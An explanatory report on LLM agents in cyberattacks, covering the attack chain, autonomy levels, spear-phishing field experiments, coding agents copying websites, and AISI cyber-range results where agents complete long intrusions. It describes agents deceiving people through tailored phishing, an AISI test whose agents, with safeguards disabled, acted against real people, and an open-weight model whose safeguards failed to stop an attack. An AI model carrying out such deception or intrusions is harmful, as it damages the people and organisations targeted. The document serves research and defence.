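# LLM agents that browse the web, write malicious code and deceive people in cyberattacks: the documented cases

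## How an LLM agent can carry out several steps of an attack

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on a vast body of text to produce text, including computer code. An LLM agent is an LLM that works toward a goal step by step. It chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, and uses the result to choose the next action. Companies use agents for research, software engineering and customer service. Criminals, state espionage groups and political activists have used agents to attack computer systems and the people who rely on them.

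In a cyberattack, an LLM agent can use the same abilities it uses in ordinary office work, such as searching the web and sorting the results, writing and running code, and writing persuasive text. Together, these abilities let one system research a company, break into its network and draft an extortion message. The share of this work done by the agent rather than a person varies widely from case to case.

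### From advice to action

Researchers don't agree on how to define an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find it even among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a more mechanical description that is easier to apply to attacks. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), an agent system consists of at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools.

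A chatbot that only gives advice leaves a person to act on it. Someone who asks it to repair a spreadsheet formula has to try the suggestion, copy back the error message if it fails, and ask again. An agent with access to the spreadsheet tests and revises the formula itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this cycle as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until the agent finishes the task or needs a person's input.

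Anthropic's example is an expense claim. A user asks the agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, takes the vendor and amount from the transcription, and uses them to determine the expense category. It then fills in the claim with these details and submits it through the company's system. If the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent uses that result to change its plan, even though nobody wrote a rule for hotel bills in advance. It has no record of the cap, so it asks the user whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, reads the policy and carries on.

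Each step of an attack can provide the information or access needed for the next. An LLM agent can use details from a list of employees to write a deceptive email, obtain a password through that email, log in to an account with the password, and use the account's contents to decide where to look next. When a step fails, the agent can use the error message to adjust its next attempt.

Tools let a model do more than write. Anthropic gives the example that, without them, Claude can read a receipt but cannot file it. An agent also needs memory, because a long task involves more information than a model can process at once, so it saves notes and reads them again later. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one Chinese-speaking espionage group kept target lists, stolen login details and standing instructions between sessions, and could resume its campaign each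 time with everything it had accumulated.

The scaffolding that holds all this together includes the loop itself, the tools, the guardrails and the management of the model's context, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026). It may also coordinate several agents, with a lead agent that divides a job among subagents working in parallel. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, write that from 2020 onward, advances in the models, the retrieval of outside documents and the use of tools turned static models into systems that act over long tasks.

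Scaffolding may be a better guide to danger than the number of techniques an attacker uses. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to compare accounts that Anthropic had banned. The group behind the first espionage campaign run largely by agents received the highest possible risk score, although dozens of medium-risk accounts had used about as many techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's software, which chained techniques together so that the model performed them instead of suggesting them. This explanation fits how the loop works, but it rests on one case, and the score is Anthropic's own and includes the damage done, so it cannot isolate the effect of the scaffolding.

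### The stages of an attack and the abilities they need

Security specialists use the term "attack chain" for the steps an attacker takes, from choosing a target to stealing data, extorting money or doing other damage. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a simple version in which the attacker surveys the target, gets within reach of a weakness, breaches the system and then pursues the goal inside it. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. It also draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and lists examples for the different stages.

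| Stage | What the attacker does | Ability it mostly draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target's staff, software and known weaknesses | Finding and sorting information |
| Weaponisation | Prepares malicious code, or a false identity such as a fake company profile | Writing and correcting code; persuading a person |
| Delivery | Gets the code or the deceptive message to the target | Persuading a person |
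| Exploitation | Gains access through a software flaw or a deceived employee | Writing and correcting code; persuading a person |
| Installation | Secures access that will last | Writing and correcting code |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines from outside | Writing and correcting code; keeping track of a long task |
| Actions on objectives | Finds valuable data, copies it out, disrupts systems or demands money | Finding and sorting information; persuading a person |

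Attacks seldom follow the stages in such a table in order. NCSC points out that a persistent attacker repeats stages, looking for whatever brings the goal closer. Once inside, the attacker has a new network to survey and may move from one compromised system to others in it, which is called lateral movement. Copying stolen data out of the victim's systems is called exfiltration. Both produce a great deal of material that somebody has to read. One valuable use of AI here, listed by Rodriguez and colleagues, is picking out the sensitive documents in a large store of files.

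An attacker can get into a system with an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of a software flaw, or through social engineering, which is deceiving people into giving access, information, money or approval. The best-known form of social engineering is phishing, and a phishing message tailored to one person or a small group is called spear phishing. An agent that can write both code and convincing messages can therefore try social engineering when an exploit fails, which a program that only scans for software flaws cannot do.

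In every row of the table, the agent needs to keep track of a long task, including which systems it has tried, which passwords worked and what the original goal was. For years this was the weak point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), an expert review, describes agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of an operation and failed to recover from simple errors without help. According to the report, no AI system was then known to have carried out a real attack from end to end. That assessment is now out of date. By September 2026 Anthropic was describing groups of agents that did the reconnaissance, broke in and stole data from several victims in parallel, for hours or days, with minimal human supervision.

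Agents mostly use old methods. Anthropic's cases involve stolen passwords, unpatched equipment, exposed services and phishing, and none depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. But agents make attacks cheaper, and Rodriguez and colleagues argue that this is the main risk, because certain stages used to need slow, expensive expert labour, which kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups.

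### Degrees of autonomy

An LLM agent can take part in an attack with different degrees of autonomy. At the lowest degree, the AI writes malicious code or drafts a message for a person to use. At the middle degree, the agent carries out steps under direction, such as running commands in a victim's network while the operator (the person or group directing the attack) decides on each target. At the highest degree, the operator sets a goal and comes back for the results, and the agent runs the attack without step-by-step direction. Anthropic arranges its 2026 cases by degree of autonomy, and Sophos, a security company, uses a similar scale, from a human at the wheel to a human in the passenger seat.

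The middle degree covers people who depend on the agent to very different extents. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal paper on civilians who take part in cyber operations, considers a politically motivated hacker who makes every operative decision while an agent contributes steps that the hacker would not have known to take. "A human was in the loop" can describe both this hacker, who could not have devised the attack alone, and an expert who uses an agent to save typing.

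A single campaign can involve different degrees of autonomy. Anthropic places a Russian espionage operation in the middle of the range because a person made each targeting decision, yet the operation also used scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and collected victims' files without human involvement. Scheduled jobs are weak evidence of machine judgement, since ordinary software has run on timers for decades. The number of choices an agent makes between one human instruction and the next is a better measure. Even in the most autonomous cases, people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning the proceeds into money.

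An attack's autonomy is also separate from its severity. Anthropic found that a human had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it reported. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper to run, but the harm depends on other things, such as what the victim's systems hold and what the attacker does with it. In one of Anthropic's cases, a group of agents collected publicly accessible documents on a schedule, without human involvement. That did far less direct harm than the theft of a government authority's identity records in the Russian operation, where a person chose the targets.

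### What each kind of evidence can show

Judging how autonomously a model acted requires evidence of who, or what, carried out each step. The closest available evidence is the model provider's records of requests, replies and tool use. These can show that a model wrote a script and ran it, and whether a person stepped in between. But outsiders usually cannot inspect them, and a provider has no such records for rival services or for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's view. Guru and colleagues analysed only the banned accounts for which they had enough detail, and Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it found, so neither set can show how common such attacks are. What operators type may also include boasts. Anthropic is careful to write that one group "claimed" it could control customers' car chargers at an energy company.

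An AI provider may be unable to observe an operation once it starts causing harm. In influence operations, where people covertly spread deceptive content, Anthropic can see the content being produced but has to rely on public reporting and data from other platforms to track it after publication.

Forensic findings come from the traces that an intruder leaves in a victim's systems. They can show how the intruder got in, where the intruder went and which data left the network. They are weaker evidence of AI's role, since a command can leave the same trace whether a person or an agent issued it. The evidence is strongest when forensic findings are combined with records of how the AI model was used. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) draws on both investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and activity seen in Google's Gemini models.

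Victims can describe the damage and disruption if they noticed the attack and choose to talk about it. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the previous year. According to the survey, this may be an underestimate because it covers only incidents that organisations identified and were willing to report. A victim may also be unable to tell whether the intruder used an agent.

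Governments can add intelligence that companies lack, but they often don't publish the grounds for it. AISI's *Incident Report* is an exception. In it, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. A public body has little reason to exaggerate its own failure. But the institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of the safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) meant to prevent misuse, so the incident is poor evidence of how the same models would behave in ordinary use.

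Of these sources, only controlled experiments let researchers repeat an attack, change one condition and compare the outcomes. A real case cannot show whether the attack would have happened without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that better detection could also produce a rise in reported attacks, so such a rise proves little. Most laboratory tests cover isolated skills, and their results transfer poorly to real networks. They can overstate a model's ability if the test questions were in its training data. They can also understate the risk when an agent fails at a step that a human partner could easily have helped it complete.

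In an early study, *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write personalised emails for more than 600 British Members of Parliament, at a fraction of a cent each. The models turned public biographical pages into short profiles and wrote messages from them, but as separate tasks. Hazell passed the output of each step to the next by hand, a job that scaffolding now does. The study showed that such messages were cheap and looked realistic, but it did not measure whether anyone would have believed them.

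## Experiments with agents that research people and write phishing messages

Hazell did not send the emails written for members of Parliament, so nobody learned how many would have worked. Later researchers tested similar messages on people and counted how many clicked the link or said they would. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues describe the largest of these experiments in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. They sent phishing messages to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular anti-phishing training.

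### The test on 7,741 university employees

The researchers gave their software only an email address for each person. The software searched the web for the address and kept the text of the first five results. Language models picked out the passages about the person and condensed them into a short profile. They then chose a suitable fictitious sender from a list and wrote a message, typically an invitation to a conference or a collaboration. All the models were open-weight and ran on the researchers' own hardware, so an attacker who worked this way would leave no records with a model provider.

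This software researched each target and wrote each message individually, the two jobs that make spear phishing expensive. It was not an agent in the strict sense, because it ran the same steps in the same order for every target.

The searches found public information on 4,010 of the employees. The researchers randomly chose 100 of them to receive messages tailored by a human writer. Another 600 received generic messages, and the remaining 3,310 received AI-tailored ones. The other 3,731 employees all received generic messages because the software had no public information about them to use for tailoring.

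The human writer, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, had five minutes to read about each target and two minutes to write. The two generic messages were a password-reset notice adapted from the university's earlier training and an AI-written invitation to a survey about internal communication.

| Message | Public information on the recipient? | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
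| Tailored by AI | Yes | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a researcher | Yes | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI-written | Yes | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, human-written | Yes | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, AI-written | No | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
| Generic, human-written | No | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |

Czybik and colleagues report that AI tailoring almost tripled the click rate, from 3.9% for all generic messages to 10.0% of the tailored messages sent (10.4% of those delivered). *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the research institute behind the study, gives the increase as 2.4 times, but in the paper that figure is the human writer's advantage over the AI.

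"Almost tripled" probably overstates the effect of tailoring. Everyone who received an AI-tailored message had a public profile, while most people who received a generic one did not, and people without a profile clicked less often on the same generic messages. Among employees with public information, 10.4% clicked on AI-tailored messages and 5.9% on generic ones, a ratio of about 1.8. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts is roughly 1.25 to 2.5, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a near-tripling is outside that range.

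Even the smaller ratio doesn't isolate the effect of personal detail, because the conference invitation and the password reset also differed in subject, and staff had already seen similar password notices in training. A cleaner test would have compared the same kind of invitation with and without the personal details.

Longer profiles did not make the AI-tailored messages more effective. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of these messages into three groups by profile length. The click rates were 12.7% for short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and 6.3% for long ones. They attribute the drop to the models' writing, because models with a lot of material paraphrased more and strayed from the concrete facts about the person.

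The responses to the generic messages are rough evidence against the alternative explanation that people with long public profiles are more careful. In the long-profile group, 10 of 183 people clicked on a generic message, the same number as in the short-profile group. For people with long profiles, the AI's research brought almost no gain over a generic message. But these numbers are small, and so are the differences in wording that the researchers measured. Well-known academics may also receive so many invitations that another one does not tempt them.

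The human writer did more than twice as well as the AI. With only 99 messages delivered, the 95% interval for the human rate is about 16% to 33%, still well above the AI's. The researchers take the human result as a sign of what better models might achieve. They chose modest models, and in a small trial with consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles.

The AI's advantage was its low cost. Generating 4,010 messages took about 50 hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $120, or $0.03 each, while the researcher needed almost 12 hours for 100. At those rates, each click on the AI's messages cost about $0.30 in searching and computing, while each click on the researcher's messages took about half an hour of a specialist's time. The $0.03 does not include the work of building the software or the cost of sending the messages.

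The ethical arrangements also affected the results. The training was mandatory, so the researchers did not ask for consent and nobody could opt out. The university's administration, its elected staff council and the data protection officers of both institutions approved the plan. Employees received a briefing a week before the first messages went out and a debriefing at the end. The researchers read every message before sending it and removed four as inappropriate. Anyone who clicked reached a page that explained the exercise. The researchers recorded clicks only as anonymous totals so that no employee could face consequences, but this meant nobody could withdraw their data. They kept the personal data on their own servers, planned to delete it at the end and did not release the code.

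The briefing probably lowered the click rates, since people who expect a phishing test read their email more carefully. The researchers cite an earlier field experiment in which people who had no warning clicked more often.

### Earlier and smaller experiments

A much smaller experiment in 2024 had suggested that AI was already as good at phishing as human experts. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities and randomly divided them into four groups. Of those who received ordinary scam mail, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for a message by human experts, 54% for the fully automated system and 56% for the system with human help. They later published the same results in a journal as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026).

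Their system was closer to a true agent. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web, read pages and stopped when it had enough material, usually after two to five sources. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the profile to write the message. The information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and in 4% the agent had researched the wrong person. Its search was easier than that of the software in Braunschweig, because participants had stated their affiliation and field when they signed up.

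Matching the experts' results was new at the time. In an earlier study with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4's messages drew clicks from 30% to 44% of recipients, while messages that people had designed using a set of psychological rules drew clicks from 69% to 79%.

But groups of about 25 people are too small to show that two click rates are equal. If 54% of a group of 25 click, the standard error, which measures how far the percentage typically varies by chance, is the square root of 0.54 × 0.46 / 25, or about 0.10. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 34% to 74%. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

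The percentages that Heiding and colleagues report correspond to clicks by 3 of 26 people for ordinary scam mail, 13 of 24 for the experts' messages, 14 of 26 for the automated system's and 14 of 25 for the system's with human help. The two AI percentages differ only because one group had one more member. The experiment shows that the automated messages beat ordinary scam mail, since a difference of 14 clicks to 3 would rarely happen by chance. It doesn't rule out that the experts were 25 percentage points better or worse than the AI.

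This is the main reason the Braunschweig study matters. With 3,177 messages delivered, the 95% interval for the AI's click rate is narrow, from 9.3% to 11.4%. The study also had enough people to reveal the effect of the public profiles, which a group of 25 would have been too small to show. Its participants were employees reading their work email, while Heiding and colleagues' participants had signed up for a study in return for a $5 gift card and expected "targeted marketing emails".

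The two studies compared AI with different human work, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether it can match a human. In the 2024 study, experts wrote a single invitation to join a research project and sent it to their whole group. The AI seemed to do as well as this well-designed message for a narrow audience, though the test was small. In Braunschweig, the researcher wrote a separate message for each person, and the AI did clearly worse.

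The smaller study has had at least as much influence. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* gives a click-through rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing, 4.5 times that of conventional attempts. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeats these figures, along with the claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. All three figures match the results of Heiding and colleagues. If their study is the source, a widely quoted statistic about phishing in general is based on 14 clicks by people at universities.

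In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) tested how much web access helps LLMs. They ran the same models with no tools, with a search engine, and with a search engine plus the ability to open pages and follow links. The models' first task was to collect contact details of computer science professors at ten leading universities. Without web access, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed 1,384 names, of which 795 were correct. When it could open pages and follow links, GPT-4o correctly named 570 professors and found email addresses for 95.9% of them.

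Finding the professors' students was harder, because their names were often one or two pages deeper. Only the agents that worked in a loop, and so could follow links, did this well. GPT-4o would open a link that might lead to a list of students, while Claude tended to stop unless the link clearly led to one.

In the second task, the agents wrote social media posts in the name of 50 of the professors. When the posts recommended research on AI, up to 93.9% passed as authentic, compared with 75.5% for the same model without web access. When they made the doubtful claim that language models are highly secure against misuse, the best rate fell to 73.5%. Three language models judged the posts by majority vote, and on a sample of 270 posts they agreed with human reviewers more than 90% of the time. The lack of genuine posts for comparison is a more serious weakness than the use of language models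 as judges, because we don't know how many real posts by these professors would have passed.

The third result needs the most care because it measures what people said they would do rather than actual clicks. Kim and colleagues report a click rate of up to 46.67% for phishing messages. In their online survey, 60 volunteers each looked at seven messages based on their own email address and said how they would respond. The highest rate was for a kind of message that 28 of the 60 said they would click on. The researchers chose a survey partly to avoid deceiving people, and it let them include participants from 25 organisations. But people may act differently when they receive a real message. Some participants even said they would click on messages whose authenticity they doubted.

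Such ratings are better for explaining why a message convinces people. Volunteers in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) rated the most heavily personalised AI-written messages as more convincing, but became suspicious when details were wrong, vague or inappropriate. This fits the Braunschweig result, where more material about a person did not produce a better message. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a similar comparison, in which volunteers rated AI-written messages based on social media posts against real spear-phishing mail.

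### Building the website behind the link

The link in a phishing message often leads to a copy of a website that the victim uses, where the attacker collects the password. Making a convincing copy used to take a programmer's time. An agent that can search the web, write code and compose messages could in principle find out which site a group of people uses, copy it and write an email that links to the copy.

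Malloy and Bissyandé (2026) tested the middle part of this sequence in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*. They ran 40 models from eight companies as coding agents that could create files and run commands without a person's approval. They gave each model five versions of a request to reproduce a particular website from a picture, which produced 200 sets of code.

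The researchers judged the results automatically. They first checked whether the code ran without errors and displayed a page. If it did, they compared a screenshot with the original, pixel by pixel. They rescaled the similarity scores so that 0% stands for the least similar site in the experiment and 100% for the most similar, so a score of 100% does not mean a perfect copy.

The paper lists results for 37 models. Of these, 21 produced at least one working site, and nine succeeded with all five requests. Overall, 82 of the 185 attempts by the listed models worked. Few of the copies closely resembled the original. Four models, all from the same company, scored between 54% and 100% for similarity, and no other model scored above 31%.

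These counts are a rough guide to the danger. Many of the failed sites needed only small corrections, which Malloy and Bissyandé did not make because they wanted to imitate a user who cannot program. Someone with modest skills would have had more working sites. Many failures also seem to come from trouble operating the programming tools, which newer models may use without difficulty. But a site that displays a page may lack the parts that would make it useful to a criminal. Pixel similarity is also a poor measure of how deceptive a site is, since a slightly shifted layout can lower the score without making anyone suspicious.

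The paper is unclear about whether any models refused, since the description of the method reports no refusals but the results include two models that refused. Two of the models that produced no working sites may therefore have refused the task, while others were unable to do it.

The researchers describe an attack that begins with web research and ends with a message to the victim, but they tested only whether agents could build the site. The agents did no research on people, and the researchers did not test whether anyone would trust the sites. The experiment shows that many coding agents could build the site for such an attack, but not that one agent can carry out the whole attack.

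### From a click to a loss

Click rates are easy to measure and can be compared across messages in the same experiment, but they are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is because they depend so much on who receives the message. Heiding also designed a test with the news agency Reuters, in which 108 older Americans agreed to receive phishing messages that chatbots had written. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, about 11% clicked. That is a fifth of the rate among the university recruits, although chatbots wrote the messages in both cases. The two groups also received different messages, so the gap cannot be put down to age.

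Recruitment can raise or lower the rate. People who have signed up for a study expect mail and may be more willing to open it. But only 60 of the 101 participants in the 2024 experiment clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, so some of the others may never have seen the message. Repeated tests are hard to interpret even within one organisation. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), an analysis of simulated phishing campaigns, finds that the data do not separate people who are always easy to deceive from people whose behaviour has changed. It also finds that repeat clicking depends on the kind of persuasion in each message and on the order of the campaigns.

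Czybik and colleagues exempted their messages from the university's mail filter, so their click rates are for messages that were all delivered. This probably made little difference, since the university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 messages in a separate check. Filters look for signs of known attacks, and a message written for a single reader resembles ordinary correspondence. The researchers note that defenders could still have blocked the campaign once they recognised features that the messages shared, such as the senders' names.

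Language models may make better phishing filters. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious 381 emails were. It caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing messages and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. But with so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%, which would make a filter unusable.

The experiments end when the target clicks the link, which in the two field experiments led to a harmless page. In a real attack, the victim usually still has to enter a password or open a file, and Malloy and Bissyandé point out that a click by itself is often not enough to compromise a system. A second login check, such as a code on a phone, can make a stolen password useless. If the intruder gets in, the account may give access to little of value, or the organisation may notice the intrusion in time.

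This gap matters most for the claim about profits. Heiding and colleagues estimate the expected income from a message by multiplying the probability of a click, the probability that a click leads to a payment, and the size of the payment, which they set at $136 based on industry figures. They measured the probability of a click but found no credible estimate of the probability of payment, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% with a median of 2.35%.

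With a click rate of 54% and the median value, a message brings in 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.73. With the 10.4% click rate from Braunschweig, it brings in about 33 cents. Both exceed the estimated cost of producing and sending a message, which is five cents. But the result depends heavily on the borrowed number. To recover the cost of developing the software, an attacker in a low-wage country would need about 2,900 targets at the highest value and about 54,000 at the lowest. Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and they say their profit estimates are therefore probably too high.

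The direction of the estimate is more believable than its size. Tailored messages used to take a specialist's time and now cost a few cents, so they can be profitable at much lower success rates. Even so, phishing's share of AI misuse has been falling in Anthropic's records of banned accounts.

The average click rate can also mislead in the opposite direction, since an intruder may need only one employee to click. Suppose that each person clicks independently, at the rates for Braunschweig employees with public information. If an attacker writes to 100 people, at least one click is almost certain even with generic messages. With only 10 people, AI tailoring raises the chance of at least one click from about 45% to 67%. On these assumptions, tailoring helps an attacker most against small groups, such as the finance staff of one company or the targets of an espionage campaign like the Russian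 one that Anthropic reported in September 2026.

This also means that a large organisation can't rely on training everyone never to click. Czybik and colleagues still recommend training that includes personalised messages, but consider technical limits on the damage more reliable. These include a second login check for all critical services, accounts that can reach only what their owners need, and networks divided so that an intruder can't easily move between parts.

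## Tests of whether an agent can complete a long attack

Dividing a network into parts protects an organisation only if intruders struggle to get from one part to the next. AISI tests how well LLM agents can move between parts of a network in cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks with machines and services. The agent gets a goal and has to plan the attack, carry it out and recover from its mistakes without human help.

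Simpler tests cover one skill at a time. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. But an intruder in a real network has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence across many machines, and an agent that can do each step may still fail to complete the whole sequence.

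AISI built a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, to test whether an agent can complete a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to control of the entire network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers deliberately included a route for it to find. The range therefore measures what an agent can do after a break-in, when a route to full control is known to exist.

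### Average steps and full completions

AISI scores a model on The Last Ones by the average number of steps it completes and by the number of attempts in which it finishes all 32. Two models can have similar averages even if only one of them ever finishes. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished one of its ten attempts, taking over the whole network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps and never finished. Without the finished attempt, Kimi K3's average falls to about 15, slightly below that of Opus 4.6.

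Which score matters more depends on what the attacker wants. A thief may find enough valuable files halfway through, while someone who wants to shut down a whole company may need to complete every step.

Both scores also depend on how much text the agent can process. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

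### From three completions in ten to six

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said in February 2026 that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as quoted by TechInformed. No model had finished The Last Ones by then. Mythos Preview became the first in April, when AISI published its results.

| Model | Results published | Average steps | Full completions |
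|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, updated in August | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Three completions in ten attempts showed that agents could finish such an attack, but not reliably. The May results, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, came from a newer version of the same model. Epoch AI, a research group, attributes some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview to the difference between the two versions. The early one was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the later one, which Anthropic gave to selected partners, was much stronger.

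The rise from three to six is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons even if the two versions were equally good. The better evidence is that the later version finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, when no model had completed it before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure is little evidence of how it would have handled the industrial equipment.

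By August, four closed models available to the public had finished The Last Ones, the best in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 did much worse, finishing it only once, but that success matters because the model is open-weight and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Long attacks are hard for agents partly because small error rates compound. Suppose every step of a 32-step attack must succeed, the agent gets one try at each, and each try has the same probability *p* of success, whatever happened before. The chance of finishing is *p*³². An agent that is 98% reliable at each step finishes about 52% of the time. At 95% it finishes about 19% of the time, and at 90% about 3%.

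The same formula can convert a completion rate into a reliability per step. One completion in ten attempts corresponds to about 93% reliability per step, three in ten to 96% and six in ten to 98%. On this simple model, the large gap in completion rates between Kimi K3 and the later Mythos Preview corresponds to a difference of about five percentage points per step. A modest improvement in a model's reliability per step can therefore greatly increase how often it completes a range.

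AISI's scores allow a rough check of the assumption that all the steps are equally hard. If they were, an agent that finished three times in ten would complete about 18 steps on average before its first failure. The first version of Mythos Preview, which finished at that rate, averaged 22. The same calculation gives 12 for Kimi K3, which averaged 17. Both models got further than they would if the steps were equally hard. This is consistent with a few difficult steps late in the chain causing most of the failures, but ten attempts per model are too few to be sure.

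Real agents also get more than one try. If an agent succeeds at 90% of its tries, notices every failure and can repeat each failed step once, its reliability per step rises to 99% and its chance of finishing the attack rises from 3% to about 72%. It may also find another route when one is blocked. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model built on the progress a different model had made against the same system. A defender who only partly cleans up after a failed attack may therefore leave fewer steps for the next one to complete.

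But a retry helps only if the second attempt can go differently. Suppose half of that 10% failure rate comes from the model misunderstanding the network or lacking a skill. Then no number of retries can raise the chance of finishing above 19%. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, designed its benchmark *CyScenarioBench* around this kind of failure. Models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix errors caused by their own actions, and one wrong belief about the network can spoil many later steps.

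The Decoder describes a chart from AISI in which the progress of older models such as GPT-4o levels off early, while that of the newest models climbs steeply beyond a million tokens. This may be because the older models keep making the same mistake, so the extra attempts that more tokens allow don't help them.

Linked errors can also raise the completion rate. If an agent fails each step 5% of the time but the failures all occur in the same 5% of attempts, it completes 95% of its attempts instead of 19%. Agents can therefore exceed the rate the formula gives, even without retries.

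AISI also estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens, the estimate was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI calculated that the length of task models could handle at this success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been every 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

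These figures come from self-contained exercises, and AISI had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small token budget. Its later version still failed to finish The Last Ones in four of ten attempts, with up to forty times as many tokens. The comparison is loose because many of the human times are estimates, but it suggests that this model struggled more with connecting the steps than with the length of the work.

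### Zero Energy: a network without a planted route

The next range was much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no planted route. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and NCSC reviewed its design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the work took five months and that AISI's chief executive had expected the range to hold for much longer.

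Two OpenAI models from autumn 2026 solved this test the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end; an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped it.

After 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 74%, but even that is higher than any model's score on the easier range. The February judgement that agents cannot reliably carry out long attacks no longer holds, at least for unmonitored networks.

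The agents received an objective and no instructions on how to reach it. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes AISI's account of agents that formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. This behavior is also the clearest example of why the simple formula fails, because an agent that can repair a broken tool or test a doubtful assumption fixes errors that would otherwise recur on every retry.

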